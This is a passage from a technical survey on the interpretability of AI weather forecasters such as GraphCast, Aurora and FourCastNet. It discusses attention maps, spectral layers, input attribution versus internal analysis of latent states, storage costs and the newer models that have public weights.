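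The larger tiles in ArchesWeather are better evidence that window borders affect the forecast. Within one block, a patch at a border receives no information from its neighbor on the other side, so the model may correct the two inconsistently. If this is the cause, the seams should move when the windows shift in the next block. Beylich and colleagues ask whether such noise would decrease with larger models or longer training, as truncation errors do in conventional models at higher resolution.

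### Attention maps

Attention weights are easy to record, and researchers often plot them for language and vision models. But arXiv searches on December 6, 2026 found no analysis of attention maps in Aurora, ArchesWeather or Pangu-Weather, another global forecaster with windowed attention.

The closest example is *AtmoRep* (Lessig, Luise and colleagues, 2023), a transformer with 3.5 billion parameters trained to fill in hidden patches of ERA5 weather data. It works on regions of, for example, 1,800 by 3,600 km, but can cover the globe by tiling them. Lessig and colleagues plotted attention in its final decoder block for a large atmospheric wave and for Hurricane Katrina on August 26, 2005, and reported that the maps match physically relevant features.

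These maps probably say little about where information comes from. According to the caption, they show attention averaged over all keys, and the supplement defines an attention map as the scores before the softmax. The value at patch $i$ would then be

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} q_i \cdot k_j = q_i \cdot \bar{k}$$

where $N$ is the number of patches and $\bar{k}$ is the average key. This depends on the query of patch $i$ and on one vector that is the same for the whole map, so it is close to a linear readout of what the patch itself contains. The input was vorticity, and it isn't surprising that a readout from it would resemble a hurricane. (Averaging after the softmax would give $1/N$ everywhere.) It would be more informative to choose one patch, such as the one just ahead of Katrina, and map the weights it gives to all the others. Lessig and colleagues mention plots for a single patch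 as an option.

Other studies plot attention in more specialized models. *Met²Net* (2025) maps attention between weather variables instead of places and finds strong links between the two components of the 10-meter wind and between temperature and cloud cover. *S²Transformer* (2025) shows separate local and long-range attention in a model that forecasts for weather stations, though this separation is largely built into the architecture. *TeleViT1.0* (2025) combines the attention weights of all layers in a wildfire model to estimate how much its local patches draw on global data and climate indices.

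Even accurate attention weights would only partly measure how much one patch contributes to another, because a large weight on a small value vector adds little. Relevance propagation, which Kasteleyn and Lucic applied to the small Aurora model, accounts for the value vectors, but it scores the input fields rather than describing what one patch passes to another.

A dictionary could provide such a description. Kasteleyn and Lucic note that Aurora omits the position-dependent term that windowed transformers usually add to the attention scores. Its scores therefore depend only on the latent vectors, which do include encoded positions. If a dictionary writes the vector at patch $i$ as a sum of directions $w_a$ with activations $\alpha_{ia}$, then, apart from constant terms and reconstruction error,

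$$q_i \cdot k_j \approx \sum_{a,b} \alpha_{ia}\, \alpha_{jb}\; \big(w_a^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, w_b\big)$$

$W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the learned query and key matrices. The number in brackets would show, for instance, whether a patch with a trough feature tends to take information from patches with a moisture feature. Hu and colleagues already have dictionaries for all 48 blocks of the air-pollution version of Aurora, so they could calculate this number without training anything new.

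### Spectral convolution in the FourCastNet family

A spectral layer can connect the whole globe in a single step. Pathak, Subramanian and colleagues (2022), in *FourCastNet*, built the original model on adaptive Fourier neural operators. As *KunPeng* (2025) describes, these convert the latent features into waves with a Fourier transform, mix them with a small network and convert them back. A simpler layer of this kind, which *Diagnosing Epistemic Uncertainty in Neural Operators* (2026) sets out, is

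$$v^{(l+1)}(x) = \sigma\Big( W^{(l)} v^{(l)}(x) + \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big[ R^{(l)}\, \mathcal{F}(v^{(l)}) \big](x) \Big)$$

The layer has two branches:

- In the global branch, $\mathcal{F}$ splits the latent field into waves, $R$ multiplies the waves that the layer keeps by learned weights, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the result back into a map.
- In the local branch, the matrix $W$ acts on the vector at each location separately.

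The function $\sigma$ then applies a fixed nonlinear curve to the sum. The global branch usually keeps only the longer waves, so fine detail has to pass through the local branch (*Dandelion*, 2026).

An ordinary Fourier transform treats the map as flat. Bonev, Kurth and colleagues report in *Spherical Fourier Neural Operators* (2023) that this causes artifacts and makes the forecasts lose energy. They replaced the Fourier waves with spherical harmonics, the natural wave patterns of a sphere, and their model ran stably for a simulated year of 1,460 steps. According to *Dandelion*, FourCastNet's second and third versions use this design as their spectral backbone.

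On a sphere, a filter that treats all places and directions alike has to multiply every wave of the same total wavenumber $\ell$ by the same weight:

$$\hat{v}'_c(\ell, m) = \sum_{c'} R_{cc'}(\ell)\; \hat{v}_{c'}(\ell, m)$$

Here $\hat{v}_{c'}(\ell, m)$ is the strength of one wave in channel $c'$, and $m$ is the number of wave crests around a circle of latitude. The weights do not depend on $m$ or on location, so the layer has no counterpart to GraphCast's well-connected nodes.

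### A latent channel after global mixing

A small example shows what happens to a local signal. Take four equally spaced points on a circle of latitude, with a storm at the first, so that one channel has the values (1, 0, 0, 0). This is the sum of a constant and two waves:

| | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Long wave | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
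| Short wave | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Global branch, without the short wave | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| After adding the local branch ($W = 1$) | 1.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

The storm has changed the channel everywhere, including at point 3 on the opposite side. A value of −0.25 there could reflect the local weather or a storm on the other side of the world. A probe at a single location may therefore detect distant weather, and a dictionary feature that is active over Africa does not necessarily describe anything there.

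The problem is a matter of degree, since information can also cross the whole mesh within GraphCast's 16 layers. A spectral filter can act mainly on nearby points if its weights $R(\ell)$ change smoothly with $\ell$ and many waves remain.

Researchers could convert a spectral layer's weights back into a map, without running the model, to see how the influence of one channel on another falls with distance. This doesn't work for attention, because its weights change with the weather.

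### Where a probe or dictionary could be attached

FourCastNet 3, by Bonev and colleagues, keeps its latent state as a map of the sphere between blocks, so the methods used on GraphCast would apply directly at those points. A probe at the encoder's output would be the least informative, because the channels there still belong to known variables.

One could also probe the two branches of the global blocks separately, before the model adds them. For example, if a probe could detect a storm 5,000 km away only from the global branch, we would know that the information had arrived through the spectral filter.

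A dictionary could instead describe the waves themselves, with one vector for each pair of $\ell$ and $m$. This might suit planetary waves and atmospheric tides, but a cyclone is compact and spreads over many waves. Position is also a difficulty, because moving a pattern east by an angle $\lambda$ multiplies its complex wave coefficients by $e^{-im\lambda}$. For $m = 2$ and a shift of 90 degrees, this factor is −1, so a linear feature that is positive for a pattern over the Atlantic may be negative for the same pattern elsewhere. Using only the magnitude of each coefficient would avoid the sign change but lose the location. *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators* (2025) extends sparse autoencoders to neural operators and could be a starting point for handling whole fields.

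FourCastNet 3 adds random noise in every processor block, so two runs that start from the same weather have different latent states. Researchers would have to use the same noise in the edited and unedited runs of a steering experiment. A dictionary might also learn features that respond only to the noise.

Gu and Last's rotation test would be particularly useful for FourCastNet 3, which applies the same filters everywhere and has no position input. Rotating all its inputs together, including terrain, sunlight and noise, should therefore rotate the latent state too. Rotating only the weather would then show which features depend on the other inputs.

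None of these experiments seems to have been done. arXiv searches on December 6, 2026 found no study of the internal states of any FourCastNet version. *Can Data-Driven Dynamics Reveal Hidden Physics?* (2025) likewise reports that there is little principled research on how neural operators learn. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* tests FourCastNet V2 without examining its internal states, so it can show whether a correction spreads from one variable to another, but not which layers or channels carry it.

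## Why internal analysis is rarer than input attribution

The lack of internal studies of FourCastNet is part of a wider pattern. Most research on how machine-learning weather models reach their forecasts uses input attribution, which scores how much each input variable or region contributed to an output, rather than examining the latent state. Beylich and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both note this imbalance. The imbalance predates the global models and has narrowed since late 2025.

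### Two literatures of different ages

Meteorologists have had a guide to explaining machine-learning models since 2019, when McGovern and colleagues published *Making the black box more transparent*. Within a few years, researchers were debating the details of attribution. *Carefully choose the baseline* (2022) discusses the reference state against which a method compares the input, and *Finding the right XAI method* (2023) is a guide to evaluating and ranking explanation methods in climate science.

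*Interpretable Machine Learning for Weather and Climate Prediction* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) divides methods for explaining trained models into three groups: those that perturb the inputs, those that use game theory to divide credit among the inputs, and those that calculate gradients. It mentions mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations, only among the challenges for future research. In March 2024 there were almost no such studies to review. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, a review from August 2026, still concentrates on attribution and only briefly mentions internal methods as promising, although at least eight studies using them had appeared by then.

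The table lists twelve studies whose main subject is the latent state of a global forecaster:

| Date | Study | Model | Main methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Richards and Balan | Aurora | linear probes |
| December 2025 | MacMillan and Ouellette | GraphCast | sparse dictionary, steering |
| March 2026 | Ren and colleagues | Baguan | sparse dictionary, gated fine-tuning |
| April 2026 | Tempest and colleagues | GraphCast | principal components, cosine similarity |
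| May 2026 | Cheon | SONNY | sparse dictionary, steering |
| May 2026 | Craig and colleagues | GraphCast, Aurora | changes in the latent state between layers |
| June 2026 | Kasteleyn and Lucic | Aurora | principal components, relevance propagation |
| July 2026 | Hu and colleagues | Aurora for air pollution | principal components, sparse dictionaries, ablation |
| 2026, after May | Beylich and colleagues | GraphCast, Aurora, ArchesWeather | intermediate decoding |
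| October 2026 | Liu and colleagues | GraphCast | sparse dictionaries |
| October 2026 | Mathai and colleagues | GraphCast | sparse features |
| November 2026 | Gu and Last | GraphCast | ablation, steering |

The count of twelve studies depends on which papers are included. The table leaves out the attention maps in *AtmoRep*, Richards and Balan's second paper on their probes, and Lehmann and colleagues' decoders for Aurora, which were meant to forecast new variables. Seven of the twelve studies examine GraphCast, and only two examine neither GraphCast nor Aurora.

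The imbalance between attribution and internal analysis is clearest in the literature as a whole. Attribution research has continued in 2026, but much of it concerns smaller models or climate patterns such as El Niño. For global weather models alone, the twelve internal studies from about a year may be nearly as many as the attribution studies.

### What attribution can answer

In an attribution study, the researcher first chooses one number $J$ from the forecast, such as the energy of the wind over a region. The simplest method is to calculate the gradient $\partial J / \partial x_i$, the rate at which $J$ changes with input $x_i$. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives this value for every input at once.

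*Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?* (2025), from the CW3E research center at the University of California San Diego, examines Cyclone Xynthia, which struck western Europe in February 2010. Using a global AI model, Baño-Medina and colleagues calculated the gradients of kinetic energy over the Bay of Biscay after 36 hours with respect to the initial weather. Physics-based models can provide the same information through an adjoint, a companion program that traces small changes backward in time. The AI model's gradients and those from an adjoint had similar patterns in space and time. When the researchers scaled perturbations based on these gradients to realistic errors in the initial state, the AI model's response also resembled that of the physics-based model.

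Weather services can send aircraft to take measurements where a forecast is most sensitive, and they can find these places with an AI model in a fraction of the time that an adjoint needs. A dictionary of features has no directly equivalent use, because it describes what a model represents, not where a better observation would help. But Xynthia is only one storm, and *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* reports that comparisons of this kind have found physically implausible sensitivities in AI weather models as well as coherent ones.

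A gradient describes only small changes. Integrated gradients, another common method, instead follow a path from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + s\,(x - x')\big)\, ds$$

The scores add up to the difference between the outputs for $x$ and $x'$. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) applies the method to graph-based Earth-system models, with the average climate as the baseline. The maps hardly change once the calculation uses more than four points along the path, so explaining one forecast takes only a handful of model runs.

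These scores identify the inputs that contributed to an output, but people can misread them as showing how to change it, as a small example in *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (2026) shows. Suppose that $J = x_1 - x_2$, the baseline is $(0, 0)$ and the input is $(1, -1)$, so $J = 2$. The gradient is $(1, -1)$ everywhere, so the scores are $1 \times 1 = 1$ and $(-1) \times (-1) = 1$, which correctly divide the output of 2 between the two inputs. But raising both inputs equally, as the scores $(1, 1)$ might seem to suggest, would leave $J$ unchanged.

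Attribution maps can also be unstable. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* reports that small changes to the input moved the peak of a map three to four times as far for a forecast five steps ahead as for one step ahead, although the forecasts changed little.

The choices behind a map also limit what it can show. *GeoXplain* (2026), a tool for Aurora, can mask parts of the input to show how the forecast changes. It masks the same area at all pressure levels, so these maps can't show the height at which moisture or wind mattered. It also attributes forecasts only to the later of Aurora's two input times, partly because this gave more interpretable maps in early tests. That is reasonable for a visualization tool, but the maps omit any influence of the earlier state on the forecast.

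### Physical experiments on the input

Researchers can also change the input and run the model forward. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, did this with Pangu-Weather, a global forecaster from Huawei. They wanted to follow a single disturbance through an otherwise steady atmosphere, but a weather model that starts from average winter conditions will not stay there. They therefore subtracted the change that the model makes to the average state:

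$$x(t+1) = N(x(t)) - \big[N(\bar{x}) - \bar{x}\big] + f$$

$N$ is Pangu-Weather, $\bar{x}$ is the average state, and $f$ is an optional forcing, such as steady heating. If $x(t) = \bar{x}$ and $f = 0$, the right-hand side equals $\bar{x}$, so anything that develops must come from the disturbance.

In the hardest of their four tests, they lowered the 500 hPa surface by up to 100 m over part of the North Pacific without adding the wind that would normally accompany it:

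| Time | Depth of the low | Wind caused by the disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 m | none |
| 1 hour | 89 m | about 5 m/s, toward the low |
| 3 hours | 74 m | up to about 10 m/s, still inward but turning clockwise |
| 6 hours | 58 m | nearly parallel to the height contours |

This is how real air approaches geostrophic balance. The agreement among the three later rows is more impressive because they come from separately trained versions of Pangu-Weather. In another test, weak lows over the subtropical Atlantic grew into hurricanes only if their initial pressure drop exceeded about 5 hPa. A stronger low, which otherwise intensified rapidly, decayed when the researchers set the humidity to zero.

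The effects of a local disturbance spread at realistic speeds, although Hakim and Masanam had expected them to reach the whole globe at once because nothing in the training rules this out. The starting states were unlike anything in the training data, so these results are harder to explain as interpolation than a good forecast score is. However, the researchers compared the results with known theory and observations and did not run the same tests in a physics-based model.

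Pangu-Weather largely restored the balance within six hours, the length of one GraphCast step. If GraphCast restores balance as quickly around a hurricane, it could have corrected any imbalance in the steered forecasts of Hurricane Ida within the first step.

Experiments like these are often better suited than internal analysis to testing whether a forecaster behaves physically. They test the whole model, and researchers can repeat them on any forecaster that accepts a modified input. But they can't show whether a model represents a hurricane as a unit, in which layer an error arises, or whether two models with the same behavior produce it through the same computation.

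### Channels without names and features without a definition

The internal studies describe several obstacles, mostly as difficulties in the work rather than as reasons such work is rare, so the link between these obstacles and the small number of studies is an inference.

The most obvious obstacle is that a model's internal channels lack the names and units that its inputs have. Beylich and colleagues attribute the poor understanding of these models to this difficulty. A meteorologist can compare a map of sensitivity to humidity at 700 hPa with theory or an adjoint, but has no such reference for channel 464. This surely discourages some researchers, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the channels of language models have no names either and researchers have studied them intensively for years.

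The difficulty of interpreting a candidate feature may better explain the difference between research on language models and research on weather models. MacMillan and Ouellette point out that concepts in language are described in language, so a reader can look at the passages where a feature is active and judge what they have in common. Fluid dynamics has no agreed definition of a feature. Some researchers define a coherent structure by whether the same air stays inside it, others by how well it compresses the data or how predictable it is. Even the labels for tropical cyclones differ between the GraphCast studies.

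Without an agreed definition, a failed internal analysis is hard to interpret. *Sparse probes and murky physics* (2026) describes a sparse dictionary trained on Walrus, the fluid model in which Fear and colleagues steered vortices. Walrus reproduced a simple shear flow fairly well, but its internal features did not match the physical decompositions the researchers tried. They could not tell whether the features were a useful description that physicists do not use or merely an effective shortcut. Attribution has a more standard test. *GNN-VIEW* deletes inputs in order of their scores and compares the effect with deleting them at random or by size. If the scores are good, the output should change fastest when the highest-scoring inputs are deleted first.

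Language-model researchers, who developed the dictionary methods, have become more cautious about them too. Leask and colleagues argue that dictionaries do not find a canonical set of units, and Gerasimov and colleagues found in 2026 that some features rarely recur in another training run. A complete account of a model's mechanisms would therefore be hard to defend if it relied on a single dictionary.

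### Public weights and access to the latent state

Judging by the dates, one reason internal analysis is rarer is that it requires a model's weights, and skillful global forecasters with public weights are recent. Pangu-Weather's weights were public by September 2023, when Hakim and Masanam posted their tests, and GraphCast appeared in *Science* two months later. Aurora followed in 2024. By then, researchers had been applying attribution to smaller climate networks for several years.

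The dates explain only part of the delay. Input tests of Pangu-Weather appeared within a year of the first paper on the model, while the first internal studies in the table came about two years after its weights became available. Linear probes date from 2016, so researchers could also have probed the smaller climate networks. They may have expected to find little of interest inside a small network trained for one narrow task.

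Some of the remaining delay is due to how new the tools are. Gao and colleagues published the TopK recipe in June 2024, and MacMillan and Ouellette applied it to GraphCast 18 months later. Biologists were somewhat quicker, with several studies of sparse features in protein models during 2025. This is a fairly normal pace for a method to spread between fields, especially when using it well requires knowledge of both.

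Access to the code is a smaller obstacle. Aurora and ArchesWeather run on PyTorch, a software library that lets users attach hooks, short functions that save or change a layer's output whenever it runs. Beylich and colleagues report that these hooks are enough to extract both models' latent states, whereas GraphCast's processor code has to be modified. This inconvenience can't have been decisive, because GraphCast is the model that researchers have studied most. Tempest and colleagues chose it because it is compact, forecasts well and was trained on openly available data. MacMillan and Ouellette have since released their code, and Gu and Last could reuse the existing dictionary instead of training their own.

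### The cost of storing latent states

Latent states take up a lot of space. MacMillan and Ouellette's 40 years of weather gave 2.39 billion node vectors per layer. At 2 bytes per number, one layer needs

$$2.39 \times 10^9 \times 512 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 2.4 \text{ TB}$$

GraphCast has eight times as many edges as nodes, so the full totals are:

| | One layer | All 16 layers |
|---|---|---|
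| Node vectors | 2.4 TB | 39 TB |
| Edge vectors | 20 TB | 313 TB |

At 4 bytes per number, all of these figures would double. MacMillan and Ouellette mention the extra storage when they explain why they left out the edges, so storage needs clearly shaped the research in this case.

Beylich and colleagues accumulated about 17 TB of data from a single year, including latent states from three models and decoded forecasts for 48 cases. Aurora probably accounts for most of it. Its 49 latent states contain about 3.6 billion numbers per forecast, ten times as many as GraphCast's node states. At 2 bytes per number, Aurora's states take up roughly 10.5 TB for the year. Beylich and colleagues say they didn't publish the full data because of its size. They released the trained translators, summary statistics and the latent states for one forecast, but anyone who wants the rest has to run the models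 again.

An attribution map that scores each of the roughly 471 million weather values in GraphCast's two input states is larger than the node vectors from all 16 layers for the same forecast (336 million numbers). But examining a storm takes maps from only a few forecasts, while a dictionary has to be trained on enough forecasts to include each type of weather many times. In MacMillan and Ouellette's study, reconstruction error leveled off only after at least 20 years of data.

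There are several ways to reduce the cost:

- Researchers can train a dictionary while the forecaster runs and discard each batch of vectors after use. This saves storage, although every new dictionary then requires running the forecaster again.
- Once a TopK dictionary exists, they can store only the active features. With 32 activations and their feature numbers at 2 bytes each, a node takes 128 bytes instead of 1,024.
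- Smaller samples are sufficient for some questions. Cheon's 3.6 million vectors of 384 numbers would fit in about 2.8 GB, and Richards and Balan's ten encoder states in about 2.7 GB.

Storage therefore can't explain why so few researchers tried even a simple probe before late 2025. It better explains why many of the existing studies cover only one layer, one year or a small version of the model. Kasteleyn and Lucic, for instance, used the small Aurora because their computing resources were limited.

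### Forecast skill and practical value

Another likely reason is that forecasters and developers judge models mainly by skill. Tempest and colleagues note that a public benchmark, WeatherBench, tracks improvements in skill over time. There is no comparable ranking of how well people understand a model. Microsoft's *Aurora 1.5*, which announces the successor to Aurora, likewise emphasizes forecast scores, reporting that the new model's probabilistic forecasts have lower errors than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 88.9% of the targets Microsoft evaluated.

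Some of the internal studies argue against this emphasis, though they don't state that it reduces interest in latent states. Hu and colleagues want air-pollution forecasting models judged by their internal mechanisms as well as by benchmarks, because a model can score well through statistical patterns that later stop holding. Gu and Last make a similar argument about insurance and disaster response. *Strategic Governance of AI Models in Earth Science* (2026) calls on the whole field to move beyond input attribution toward mechanistic interpretability.

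An emphasis on forecast skill should discourage both methods, since explaining a forecast doesn't improve it, but attribution also helps with work that weather services already do, such as choosing where to take extra measurements. Internal analysis doesn't yet have a comparable proven benefit. Gu and Last tested amplifying features inside GraphCast, setting the strength for each storm using only the other storms. In that test, a simple statistical correction did about as well as amplifying the vorticity feature and much better than amplifying the convection feature. A clear improvement in forecasts would probably attract more researchers to internal analysis than further arguments about trust would.

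### Newer models with public weights

Because this research concentrates on GraphCast, it lags behind the models now in use. In August 2026, Google released WeatherNext 3, which takes live satellite observations as input and starts a new forecast every hour. Google reports a resolution as fine as 0.05 degrees, compared with 0.25 degrees for GraphCast. Google had deprecated its GraphCast forecast datasets on July 29, according to its *Release notes*. Aurora 1.5 adds 22 weather variables, hourly forecasts and ensembles to the original Aurora.

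Most of the newer models are nevertheless open to internal study:

| Model | Public weights |
|---|---|
| GraphCast, now also called WeatherNext Graph | yes |
| GenCast, now also called WeatherNext Gen | yes |
| WeatherNext 2 | yes, at 0.25 and 1 degree |
| WeatherNext 3 | apparently not at launch |
| Aurora 1.5 | yes |

Google provides code and weights for the first three and recommends WeatherNext 2 for new projects. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext 3* describes access to the newest model through Google products, enterprise services and forecast data. Engadget's *Google's new AI weather model uses live satellite data for higher-resolution forecasts* directed readers who wanted to build on an open model to an earlier version of WeatherNext, which suggests that the weights of WeatherNext 3 were not available at launch.

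Extending the GraphCast analysis to WeatherNext 2 would take more than rerunning it. MacMillan and Ouellette note that later versions of GraphCast's architecture use attention to pass messages between nodes. Even without that change, a dictionary trained on GraphCast's vectors would not fit a separately trained network. Aurora 1.5 is an easier next step because Microsoft built it by fine-tuning the original Aurora. Researchers could apply existing Aurora probes to it unchanged and see which directions still predict the same quantities.
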